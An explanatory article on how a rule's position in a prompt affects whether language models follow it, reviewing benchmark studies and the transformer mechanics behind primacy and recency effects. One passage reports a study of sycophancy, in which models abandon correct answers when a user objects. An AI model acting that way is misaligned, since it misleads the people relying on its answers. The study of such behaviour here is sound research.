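# Position bias in instruction-following, and whether shuffling rules and adding emphasis reduce it

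## What is position bias in instruction-following?

Position bias in instruction-following is a change in how often a language model follows a rule, caused by the rule's position in the prompt rather than its content. A language model is a program that writes text by continuing the prompt it receives, and developers steer it by including rules in the prompt, such as keeping answers short, replying in a fixed format or never quoting a price. A model may follow the same rule more often at the top of a list than in the middle, and a developer can't spot this problem by rereading the list. Common countermeasures are to shuffle the rules or to mark the ones that matter most with capitals, bold type or the word IMPORTANT.

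Take an online furniture shop that runs a customer-service assistant. Its developer writes five rules and could list them in either of these orders:

| Place | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reply in at most 80 words. | Do not promise a delivery date. |
| 2 | Do not use exclamation marks. | End with the ticket number. |
| 3 | Address the customer by first name. | Reply in at most 80 words. |
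| 4 | Do not promise a delivery date. | Address the customer by first name. |
| 5 | End with the ticket number. | Do not use exclamation marks. |

Both versions require the same reply. No rule refers to another, and one reply can satisfy all five. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the assistant avoids promising a date in 97% of replies under Version B and in 91% under Version A, over enough conversations to rule out chance. The wording of the rule is identical, so the six-point difference must come from the order. But the rule's neighbours changed along with its move between fourth and first place, so either change, or both, could have caused the difference. Separating the effect of position from that of neighbours requires testing many orders.

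### What the model receives

The numbered list is a convenience for human readers. The model receives one sequence of tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines tokens as atomic units such as a word or a piece of a word. A chat application stores a conversation as separate messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. Before the model runs, software called a chat template joins the messages into a single string and inserts control tokens that mark where each begins. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run such models, describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

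A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the one used in its Claude apps, which starts every conversation, provides current information and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. OpenAI, however, reserves "system" for messages it adds itself, so the furniture shop's rules would go in a "developer" message and do the same job there.

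In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Purpura, Wang and colleagues at the bank Capital One use test prompts that begin with a system message. It gives the model a writing task, tells it to comply with all the requirements that follow, and lists up to 20 of them. The user's turn then names a product, and a marker opens the assistant's turn, where the model starts its reply. The user's turn and the marker therefore separate the last rule from the reply. In a long conversation, thousands of tokens may separate them.

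A response follows a rule when it does what the rule requires, even if the rule didn't cause it to. Many replies, for example, would contain no exclamation marks without any rule against them. Compliance is also separate from quality. As Purpura and colleagues point out, a model can be accurate but non-compliant, or the reverse. A short program can check some rules, such as a word limit, while others need judgement, such as deciding whether "it should be with you by Friday" promises a date. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, used only rules that a program can check and counted near misses as failures, so a 48-word reply would break a rule that demands 50 words.

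### Primacy, recency and the weak middle

Position bias can take several forms. In a primacy effect, earlier items have more influence than later ones, and a recency effect is the reverse. When both occur, performance is high for items at either end and low for those between them, so a plot of performance against position is U-shaped, with a weak middle. The terms "primacy" and "recency" come from research on human memory, and Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) draw the parallel explicitly in *Lost in the Middle*. For lists of rules, Purpura and colleagues report both effects among the five models they tested.

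Much of what people cite about position bias, however, concerns other tasks, such as finding a fact in a long text. An earlier paper also called *Lost in the Middle* (2023) moved the passage that answers a question to different points in a long input and found that models used it best at the beginning or end. Later results are more mixed. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini-2.5-flash and Deepseek-v3.2-chat extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth, while Claude-4.5-haiku's accuracy at drawing inferences fell to nearly 50% in the middle. Results also vary by task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test on long documents, models show the usual weakness in the middle when they must supply a word or a paragraph, but most do best there when they must supply a missing sentence, apparently because they rely on surface cues.

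Other studies test position bias when a model chooses one option from a list. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, asked gpt-3.5-turbo to pick the label that fits a text, then shuffled the labels and asked again. The answer changed in 87.9% of cases on a dataset with 42 labels and in 35.7% on a dataset of banking queries. The model leaned towards labels near the top of the list. However, options usually carry letters, and a model may favour the letter "A" wherever it appears. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) concluded that preference for a letter was a larger cause than preference for a position, which was less regular.

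Slot preference persisted without letters in at least one recent case. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested a Qwen model that chose the best image from a small set, with arbitrary two-character codes in place of letters. The model still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected if its choices were spread evenly across positions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also reports position bias in reward models, which score answers during another model's training.

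Following a rule differs from both of these tasks, so evidence about them may not apply to it. A search test is hard because the model must find one relevant passage in a great deal of irrelevant text, but the furniture shop's rules take up only about thirty words, all of them relevant. A model can also register a rule and still break it. In Vasileva's test, Llama 3.1 405B passed 46.4% of rules outright but averaged 74.6% on a scale that gives credit for partial compliance. She reads this as a sign that models often understand a rule but fail to keep to it while writing.

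Another reason option choice is a poor guide to rule-following is that only one option can be chosen, so a preference for the first slot makes the others less likely to be picked. Several rules can be followed at once. For example, a reply can open with the customer's first name and end with the ticket number. Even among the better-studied tasks, the shape and severity of the bias vary with input length and task demands, as *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Results from search and option choice are best treated as hypotheses that still need to be tested on rules.

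### Counting followed rules

Two measures recur throughout the research. Rule-level accuracy is the share of all rules that the responses followed, counted one by one. All-rules accuracy is the share of responses that followed every rule. Let there be *m* responses and *n* rules, and let $c_{ij}$ equal 1 if response *i* follows rule *j* and 0 if it does not. In the form that Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, give them:

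$$\text{rule-level accuracy} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij}$$

$$\text{all-rules accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij}$$

The product in the second formula is 1 only if every factor is 1, so a single broken rule turns the whole response into a failure. Here are three imaginary replies from the furniture shop's assistant:

| | 80 words | No exclamation marks | First name | No delivery date | Ticket number | Rules followed | All five? |
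|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Reply 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Reply 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Rule-level accuracy is (5 + 4 + 3) / 15 = 80%. All-rules accuracy is 1/3, or about 33%. If all three failures had been in Reply 3, rule-level accuracy would still be 80%, but all-rules accuracy would be 67%.

Real models differ in this way. Over lists of one to twelve rules, Vasileva found that Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 42.1% of rules and satisfied the whole list 39.4% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B followed more of the rules (46.4%) but satisfied the whole list only 12.4% of the time.

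The choice of measure affects how large a position bias looks. Suppose a model follows each of five rules 90% of the time and its failures are independent. It then follows all five in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of responses. If one rule's position in the list lowers its rate to 80%, the average rate across rules falls by two points, to 88%, but the share of responses that follow all five rules falls by about seven points, to 52%.

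Papers name these measures inconsistently, so anyone comparing figures across papers has to check the formulas. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the widely used IFEval test, uses "instruction-level" for the count of single rules and "prompt-level" for the all-rules measure. Zeng and colleagues use "instruction-level" for the all-rules measure, because they treat the whole request as one instruction. Purpura and colleagues use "prompt-level" accuracy for the share of rules followed in each response.

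Neither measure shows by itself which place is good or bad. For that, Purpura and colleagues calculate compliance by position:

$$\text{PosCC}_p = \frac{\text{responses that follow the rule in place } p}{\text{responses to prompts with at least } p \text{ rules}}$$

The comparison is fair only if easy and hard rules appear about equally often in every position, so they drew a balanced sample of 4,000 prompts from a pool of more than 765,000. List length can also distort the comparison, because models tend to follow each rule less often in longer lists. Only lists of twenty rules have a position 20, so a drop in compliance from position 1 to position 20 is clear evidence of position bias only among lists of equal length.

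Other studies reorder the whole list and compare total scores, which can also miss a position effect. If being last lowered any rule's accuracy by ten points, every order would include the same ten-point loss, and rule-level accuracy would not change. Such differences in method may partly explain why published results diverge. Vasileva found a negligible correlation between place and success, while Zeng and colleagues found a gap of about seven points between extreme orders for one small model.

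### Shuffling and emphasis

Shuffling means putting the rules in a random order. A researcher can do it for each test prompt, as Vasileva does, so that no rule always sits in the same place. A developer can do it for each training example, or for each call to a finished model.

An emphasis decorator is anything added to a rule to make it prominent without changing what it requires, such as capitals, bold type, a warning word or a symbol. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. "IMPORTANT: do NOT promise a delivery date" is the shop's rule with two decorators. "Do not promise a delivery date, even if the customer insists" is a different rule because it settles a case the original left open, so a test comparing the two would measure the effect of wording as well as emphasis. Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code, its coding tool, suggest adding "IMPORTANT" or "YOU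 MUST" to improve adherence, and also warn that rules get lost when the instruction file grows too long. The guide gives no measurements to support this advice.

### When order is part of the instruction

Sometimes a model should behave differently when its instructions are reordered, and that difference is not position bias. "Summarise the complaint, then translate the summary" describes a procedure that changes if the steps are reversed. An exception that begins "ignore the previous rule if the customer is a business" depends on which rule comes before it. Order can also determine which instruction takes precedence. Under OpenAI's specification of October 2025, a later instruction overrides an earlier one of the same authority if the two conflict. A user who asks for a formal tone and then a casual one should therefore get the casual one, and a user who makes the same requests in the opposite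 order should get the formal one.

A sound test of position bias uses independent rules that a single response can satisfy together. Zeng and colleagues filter out conflicting combinations before reordering the rules. Vasileva does the same with an automatic compatibility check, which rejected about 32% of random combinations of four rules and about 98% of combinations of twelve. Her rules are artificial and unusually strict (avoid a given letter, write an exact number of paragraphs), so ordinary business rules probably conflict less often. Even so, a developer who shuffles a long list without checking for conflicts may change what the rules require.

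## How much does a rule's position change whether it is followed?

The measured effect of position ranges from undetectable to tens of percentage points. The largest gaps come from lists of hundreds of rules, in which models follow early rules more often than late ones. In lists of ten or twenty rules, some researchers find no consistent effect, while others find that some models follow early rules more often and other models follow late rules more often.

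### Lists of hundreds of rules

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report while following between 10 and 500 rules. Each rule requires the report to include a given word exactly. The words come from company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and a program checks the report for them. The team tested 20 models from seven providers, using five random sets of words, balanced for difficulty, at each list length. With 500 rules, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed about 69% of them.

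The study measured position bias by dividing the error rate in the last third of each list by the error rate in the first third. A ratio above 1 means that the model broke late rules more often, which is a primacy effect. The results cover 23 configurations, including three models that each appear in two reasoning settings. The ratio exceeded 1 in 21 configurations at 250 rules and in all 23 at 500 rules, where it ranged from 1.04 to 1.78.

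At 100 rules, seven configurations had ratios below 1, including GPT-4.1 (0.65) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.51), so the results are less consistent than the paper's word "universal" suggests. Some of these ratios are based on very few errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had a ratio of 0.17 but missed only about eight words across all five runs.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues report that the ratio peaks at around 150 to 200 rules and mostly falls to between 1.0 and 1.5 beyond 300. They read the fall as a change from selective failure to failure across the whole list, and they infer that placing important rules first helps less at extreme lengths. But a ratio of error rates has to approach 1 when a model breaks nearly every rule, because no error rate can exceed 100%. Compliance rates are easier to interpret. Let *e* be the overall error rate and *r* the ratio. If the middle third's error rate lies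 halfway between the other two (an assumption, since the paper doesn't give it), then:

$$e_{\text{first}} = \frac{2e}{1+r}, \qquad e_{\text{last}} = \frac{2er}{1+r}$$

Applied to some of the published figures, this gives approximate rates for each end of the list:

| Model | Rules | Overall accuracy | Error ratio | First third followed | Last third followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 250 | 97.8% | 2.33 | 99% | 97% |
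| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 80.0% | 3.37 | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 250 | 44.5% | 2.89 | 71% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 500 | 68.9% | 1.78 | 78% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 500 | 8.5% | 1.17 | 16% | 1% |

For o3, a ratio of 2.33 amounts to a difference of about two percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku probably followed about one early rule in six and almost no late ones, although its ratio of 1.17 looks like uniform failure. Putting the important rules first would still have made a large difference for that model at 500 rules.

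Every rule in IFScale requires a particular word, and models mostly broke these rules by leaving the word out. At 500 rules, Llama 4 Scout omitted a word about 35 times as often as it wrote a variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability". But a model that loses track of another kind of rule, such as the furniture shop's ban on exclamation marks, may still comply by accident.

The models in IFScale also date from mid-2025 or earlier. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, reran the test in 2026 and found the improvement described in its report's title, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Higher overall accuracy doesn't by itself remove position bias, but if the bias sets in when a model begins to fail, as Jaroslawicz and colleagues believe, newer models should show it only in longer lists.

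Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, makes the more basic objection to keyword tests that all the words must fit into one coherent report, so each extra rule also makes the writing harder, and nobody can tell how much of the decline comes from the number of rules. Kutomanov instead gives the model a meaningless text and a list of rules that each replace one word with another. No replacement interferes with any other, and a program computes the correct answer. Each occurrence of a listed word is then a separate trial, with a known place in the answer and a known rule number.

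Kutomanov ran 642,430 such trials on GPT-4o mini and fitted a smooth curve to each of five factors, including the number of rules and a rule's number in the list. This separates the effect of position from that of list length, which simpler designs often confound. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of replacements correctly, and about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing. In IFScale, the same model followed 94% of the rules when given ten, but only 66% when given fifty. The number of rules a model can handle therefore depends heavily on the kind of rule, and the list length at which position starts to matter probably does too.

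### Lists of up to twenty rules

Purpura and colleagues used shorter lists of more ordinary rules, such as keeping paragraphs to a few sentences, avoiding certain keywords and supporting every claim. They report results for seven models, although they mention only five in the abstract. Compliance fell towards the end of the list for Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B. It rose for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B. They plot these rates but don't tabulate them, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

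Part of the decline in the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models may come from list length, because nearly all the models complied less in lists of more than 15 rules, and those lists supply most of the late positions. Length can't explain the rise in the other three models, since longer lists should have lowered their compliance at late positions.

The results for the final positions are also the least certain. Claude's and Gemini's compliance rose sharply at position 19 and fell abruptly at position 20. If the 4,000 prompts divide evenly among the twenty list lengths, only about 200 have a twentieth rule, and each of the 21 possible rules fills that slot about ten times. The rules vary widely in difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 8B followed the one about dashed lists in 7% of cases and several others in nearly all. A slightly uneven mix of rules at position 20 could therefore produce the fall without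 any effect of position.

In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) at IBM found no evidence that models follow rules in the middle of a list less often than those at the start or end. They attached ten program-checkable rules to each of 538 requests, screened out contradictory combinations and shuffled the order. They made shorter lists by removing rules at random. Models followed a smaller share of the rules as lists grew from two rules to ten. The share fell from 88% to 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the five open models tested, and from 56% to 39% for Mixtral 8x7B, the worst.

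Elder and colleagues calculated compliance at each position and found no consistent relationship between the two across models. Models generally followed rules in the middle at least as often as the first or last, so the greater number of middle positions does not seem to explain the fall in compliance on longer lists.

The researchers attribute part of the fall in compliance to rules that are compatible but hard to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words and never repeating a word. To measure this difficulty, they gave a model two rules at a time and counted how often it broke at least one. The resulting conflict score averaged 0.24 for lists of two rules and 2.03 for lists of ten. For Llama 3.3 70B, compliance was lower on requests with higher scores.

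This null result does not necessarily contradict Purpura and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B favoured early rules while Mixtral 8x7B favoured late ones. Both teams tested all three models, and opposite preferences would also produce no consistent relationship across models. Elder and colleagues don't publish the rates for each position, so readers can't check whether individual models favoured early or late rules. With 538 responses per position, the margin of error on the difference between two positions is about six points, which would hide a modest preference.

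The direction of the bias also seems to vary between tests of the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed late rules more often in the test by Purpura and colleagues but early ones more often in IFScale, where its error ratio was 1.77 at 250 rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the same reversal, with an IFScale ratio of 2.06 for its preview version.

Kutomanov also summarises an older study by Li and colleagues, who asked models to write texts containing between 3 and 20 required words. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B more often included words near the start of the list, while Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B more often included words near the end. Llama 3.1 8B, the close successor to Llama 3 8B, had the opposite bias to it in the later test. A model's family is therefore not enough to predict which end of a list it will favour.

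### One rule in a long configuration file

Coding agents are models that edit files and run commands in a software project, and many read a configuration file of project rules when a session starts. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) put a rule in such a file telling Anthropic's Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". Claude Code then carried out programming tasks, and a program checked each function for the comment. Agents never wrote the comment without the rule (0 of 524 functions in the main baseline), so its presence is good evidence that the agent followed the rule.

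The study covers 1,650 sessions. Its main part used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied four features of the file:

| Feature | Versions compared | Functions that followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| File length | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Rule's position in a 250-line file | line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | one, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
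| Contradicting rule in a second file | absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four features made a statistically detectable difference. McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypothesis of no effect predicted the data about ten times better than its rival for file length, and about nineteen times better for the contradicting rule. For position and number of files, the study only failed to find a difference.

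The rule was followed most often on line 2 and least often on line 250, a gap of 5.9 points. McMillan made ten comparisons between positions, so a gap of that size could easily appear in one of them by chance. The margin of error was also about 5.9 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to nearly twelve points. McMillan concludes that the data rule out position effects above roughly six points, but that would follow only if the observed gap had been zero. McMillan calculates that the study had a 99% chance of detecting a ten-point effect, so a large effect is unlikely, but a moderate advantage for the top of the file remains possible.

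The task and the number of functions already written in a session both influenced compliance much more than position did. The agent followed the rule in 71.3% of functions when building an analytics dashboard and in 45.1% when reworking an existing sidebar. On average, the odds that a function carried the comment fell by 5.6% with each further function, though the decline was uneven and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall downward trend. McMillan noticed this decline during the analysis and had not planned to test for it, so it needs replication.

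McMillan's setting also differs from a crowded rule list. The file's other lines were realistic project guidance, but the study measured only one very simple rule. In IFScale, a single report must follow hundreds of rules of the same kind.

### Moving rules to another message

Developers can also choose which message to put the rules in. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay. Five of the rules appeared in every prompt and covered the word count, number of paragraphs, first word, closing sentence and exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Eliav put all the rules either in the system prompt or in the user's turn, before the essay task.

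Eliav also wrote the rules in four formats: plain text, continuous prose, a table and Markdown, a notation that marks headings and lists with symbols. At 160 rules, the choice of message and the choice between Markdown and plain text had these effects on rule-level accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | User's turn instead of system prompt | Markdown instead of plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 | +2.1 |
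| Qwen 35B | +5.1 | −4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no clear difference | +1.2 |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 | −0.8 |

Two models followed the rules better when the rules were in the user's turn instead of the system message, and two others followed them worse. These differences are weak evidence about the effect of early or late positions, because the rules came before the essay task in both versions. Moving the rules changed their role and the control tokens around them but hardly changed their distance from the reply. The models probably differ in how they treat system and user messages.

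Eliav's error margins are also probably too narrow, because the calculation counts every rule in every response as a separate observation, even though rules within one response tend to fail together. For instance, some of Gemini's responses contained leftover reasoning and no essay, which breaks many rules at once. Each figure for placement compares two sets of 80 responses, but the calculation treats each set as about 12,800 observations. The 1.8-point difference for Qwen 27B may therefore be noise, though the larger differences are less likely to be.

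Markdown had no reliable advantage over plain text. In every model, it helped at some list lengths and hurt at others, and only Qwen 35B did clearly better with one format, plain text, at five of the six lengths. Writing the rules as prose or in a table made little difference for four models but substantially lowered Gemini's accuracy. At 80 rules, Gemini's accuracy was 10.7 points lower with prose than with plain text and 15.0 points lower with a table.

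The number of rules mattered more than their placement or format. All-rules accuracy ranged from 59% to 94% across the five models at 10 rules and from 9% to 31% at 40. At 80 rules it was below 2% for every model. Almost every response to a list that long counts as a failure, so all-rules accuracy can't show an effect of either placement or format.

Moving a single instruction between turns of a conversation can also have side effects. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) studied a test of sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects. In this test, the user's objection comes with an instruction to reply concisely. When the researchers moved that instruction, unchanged, into the original question, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 5.1 points less often. Qwen3 4B showed no meaningful change, which they confirmed with an equivalence test.

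The multiple-choice version produced opposite effects in two models, +19.0 points for Qwen2.5 3B and −7.8 points for Qwen3 4B. But the wording of its instruction also changed slightly between turns, so the free-form result is more reliable. Neither result measures whether the model followed the instruction that was moved.

Reply length comes closer to doing so. When the order to answer with a single letter came with the objection, Llama's typical reply to the objection was one character. When the order came with the earlier question, the typical reply to the objection was 284 characters. The order may have stopped influencing Llama by the second reply, or Llama may have reasonably applied it only to the first answer. Qwen3 4B kept to one character in both cases.

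A rule's position may matter more in longer conversations, because requirements can build up over many turns. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a test in which up to six requirements accumulate over a 20-turn conversation. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. This puts the requirements close to the reply, but it also gathers them in one place and states them twice, so recency may account for only part of the gain.

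### Why the results differ

The studies of position within a single prompt differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Rules | Data behind each comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | 10 to 500 required words | 5 reports per list length | Late rules fail more often at 250 and 500 rules |
| Purpura and colleagues | 1 to 20 writing rules | about 4,000 responses at position 1, 200 at position 20 | Direction differs by model |
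| Elder and colleagues | up to 10 rules on form and wording | 538 responses per position | No consistent pattern |
| McMillan | 1 measured rule in a 250-line file | 50 sessions per position | No detectable difference |

List length is the most obvious candidate explanation. When a model follows nearly every rule, position can make little difference, and in IFScale the bias grew as models began to fail. GPT-4o followed 83% of 50 rules and already had an error ratio of 1.67. GPT-4.1 followed 99% of 50 rules and reached the same ratio only at 250 rules, when it followed 74%.

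A high failure rate alone doesn't produce a primacy effect. Elder and colleagues found no regular pattern by position across their models, even though Mixtral 8x7B broke most of the rules in their ten-rule lists. The type of rule may explain this. If two rules are hard to satisfy together, one of them may fail wherever it is in the list. Whether a model forgets a required word is more likely to depend on the word's place in the list. The evidence fits this explanation, but no one has tested it by giving the same models both types of rule at the same list lengths.

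Randomisation doesn't distinguish the studies that found a position effect from those that didn't. Jaroslawicz and colleagues drew their words at random; Purpura and colleagues, Elder and colleagues, and Vasileva shuffled their rules; and McMillan moved one identical rule through the file. Combining results from lists of different lengths is a bigger weakness, and it affects Purpura and colleagues' curves most.

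The studies with null results weren't precise enough to exclude modest effects. Zeng and colleagues found a seven-point gap for one small model, which is close to the smallest difference that Elder and colleagues or McMillan could reliably have detected. That gap also comes from reordering the whole list, with the model doing better when hard rules came first than when easy rules did. It could therefore exist even if no single position were better than another on average.

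Newer models may be less sensitive to position, but these studies can't show it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a position effect in both tests that included it, while McMillan detected none in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks were so different that the model's age is only one possible reason. A fair comparison would give an old and a new model the same rules, in the same lists, with every rule appearing in every position.

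### The claim that rules in the middle lose 30 to 50%

The IFScale ratio can't show whether models follow rules in the middle of a list less often, because it compares the first third of the list with the last and leaves out the middle third. Advice for developers often treats this effect as settled. For example, tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog, cites IFScale to support its claim that models follow the first few rules reliably, that the last few have a reasonable chance of being followed, and that those in between are followed less well. Its example is an escalation rule placed eleventh in a list of eighteen.

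Some versions of the advice put the loss for rules in the middle at 30 to 50%, but none of the studies above reports a loss that large. Elder and colleagues tested specifically whether middle rules were followed less often and found that they generally did as well as the others. In McMillan's 250-line file, the agent followed the rule in 64.0% of functions when the rule was in the centre, compared with 67.7% at the top and 61.8% at the bottom. A 30% loss relative to the top would have meant about 47% in the centre, and the study was large enough to detect that drop.

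Losses as large as 50% do occur under other conditions. The estimates for GPT-4.1 mini at 250 rules imply a gap of more than 50 points, but this gap is between the first and last thirds of the list. Kutomanov also cites a study by Mittal in which models had to solve a second task while following rules about the form of their answer. Compliance fell by up to 50% for rules that the model had to carry out at the end of its answer, regardless of where the rules appeared in the prompt. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

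## Why does position matter to a language model?

A language model uses some parts of its prompt more than others. Even before training, the way it combines tokens favours the start and the very end of the prompt, and training can strengthen or weaken either tendency. These causes explain much of how models recall items from a list, but less of how they follow rules, because some models favour early rules and others favour late ones.

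### How a model combines tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer updates every vector. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that attention is the only part of a layer that passes information from one token to another.

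For each token, attention computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. Comparing the query of token *i* with the key of token *j* gives a score $s_{ij}$, which is high when *j* is relevant to *i*. The scores then become positive weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{i} e^{s_{ik}}} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

The attention output for token *i* is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these weights. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant has written "Your sofa will arrive". If attention at the last token puts enough weight on the rule against promising a delivery date, the rule can still keep the reply from naming a day.

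The sum stops at *i* because of the causal mask, which prevents any token from drawing on later ones. Models need the mask in training because they learn by predicting the next token at every position in a text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that without the mask, each position would have access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. The mask also applies when the trained model processes a prompt, so in the shop's list, the vectors for the fifth rule can carry information about the first four, but the vectors for the first rule carry nothing about the other four.

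Most models also have a positional encoding, which makes the scores depend on where tokens are as well as what they mean. One kind, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Because the scores are exponents in the formula above, this linear penalty makes attention decay exponentially with distance, as *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) notes. Another kind, rotary encoding (RoPE), rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are. Under simplifying assumptions, Wu and colleagues show that RoPE also weakens attention to distant tokens, though much more gradually.

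### Four tokens and two layers

A small example shows the effect of the causal mask alone. It has four tokens, two layers and no positional encoding, and each position averages equally over itself and all earlier positions. After the first layer, position one contains only token one, position two contains half each of tokens one and two, position three contains a third each of the first three tokens, and position four contains a quarter of each token.

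In the second layer, position four averages these four mixtures. Token one is in all of them, while token four is only in the last:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{token 1:}\quad & \tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right) = \tfrac{25}{48} \approx 52\% \\
\text{token 2:}\quad & \tfrac14\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right) = \tfrac{13}{48} \approx 27\% \\
\text{token 3:}\quad & \tfrac14\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right) = \tfrac{7}{48} \approx 15\% \\
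\text{token 4:}\quad & \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac{3}{48} \approx 6\%
\end{aligned}$$

The last position matters most because the model predicts the next token there. After one layer, the last position drew 25% from each of the four tokens, so the preference for the start comes entirely from stacking layers. With more layers, information from early tokens reaches the last position both directly and through every position in between.

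Wu and colleagues prove a more general version that doesn't require equal weights. As layers are added to a network made only of masked attention, the last position's content converges on the first token alone. Working models don't collapse this way, so other parts of the network must counteract the effect.

Positional encoding is one of them. If each step back halves a token's weight, position four puts 8/15 of its attention on itself and 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15 on tokens three, two and one. After two layers, the start has lost its advantage, but the curve has a single peak at token three, so the middle isn't weak.

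Wu and colleagues show that this is generally true of a mask combined with exponential decay. The peak lies roughly

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

tokens back from the last position, where *t* is the number of layers after the first and *m* is the strength of the decay. In the example, *t* is 1 and $e^m$ is 2, which puts the peak one token back. Adding layers moves it towards the start, and stronger decay moves it towards the end. It is tempting to explain the weak middle as a mask that favours the start plus an encoding that favours the end, but in this simplified network those two forces give one hump and not a U.

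A residual connection can supply the missing piece. In a real transformer, each layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing that vector, so every position keeps some of its own content. If each position in the original example keeps half of its vector and takes the other half from the equal average, the last token becomes the strongest and the middle becomes weak:

| Version of the example | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
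|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Mask, weight halved at each step back | 18% | 24% | 29% | 28% |
| Mask and residual connection | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

(The middle row adds up to 99% because of rounding.)

Another component, layer normalisation, rescales the vectors to keep their size stable. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* that it also biases the model towards recent tokens, even without positional encoding.

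### The curve before training

The equal averaging in the example closely describes an untrained model. When the weights are random, the attention scores are close to zero, so every visible token gets about the same share of attention. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, used this fact to extend the calculation with residual connections to any number of tokens and layers. The resulting formula gives a U-shaped curve for a deep, untrained network.

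Chowdhury then tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, by measuring how strongly a small change in each of 2,048 input tokens affected the final position. With random weights, the ranking of positions matched the prediction with a correlation of 0.99, and removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference. The U-shape was deeper in the fully trained model, where the strongest position had about 1,000 times the influence of the weakest, compared with about 100 times before training.

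Before training, almost all of the advantage at the end belongs to the final token. This barely helps the last rule in a system prompt, because the final token of a chat prompt is usually part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Training spread the advantage over the last 10 to 15% of the text, which could include the final rules if the user's message is short. Chowdhury doesn't claim that influence measured this way equals the ability to retrieve information, and results from a model of this size may not apply well to larger ones.

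Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) studied larger models in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. In ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, they measured how much each layer relied on attention and how much on its residual connection. They used these measurements, the mask and the positional encoding to predict each input token's influence on the next token, then compared the prediction with the measured influence. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the predicted influence would have to shift by an average of 9% of the text's length to match the measurements. When the prediction left out residual connections, the average was 62%.

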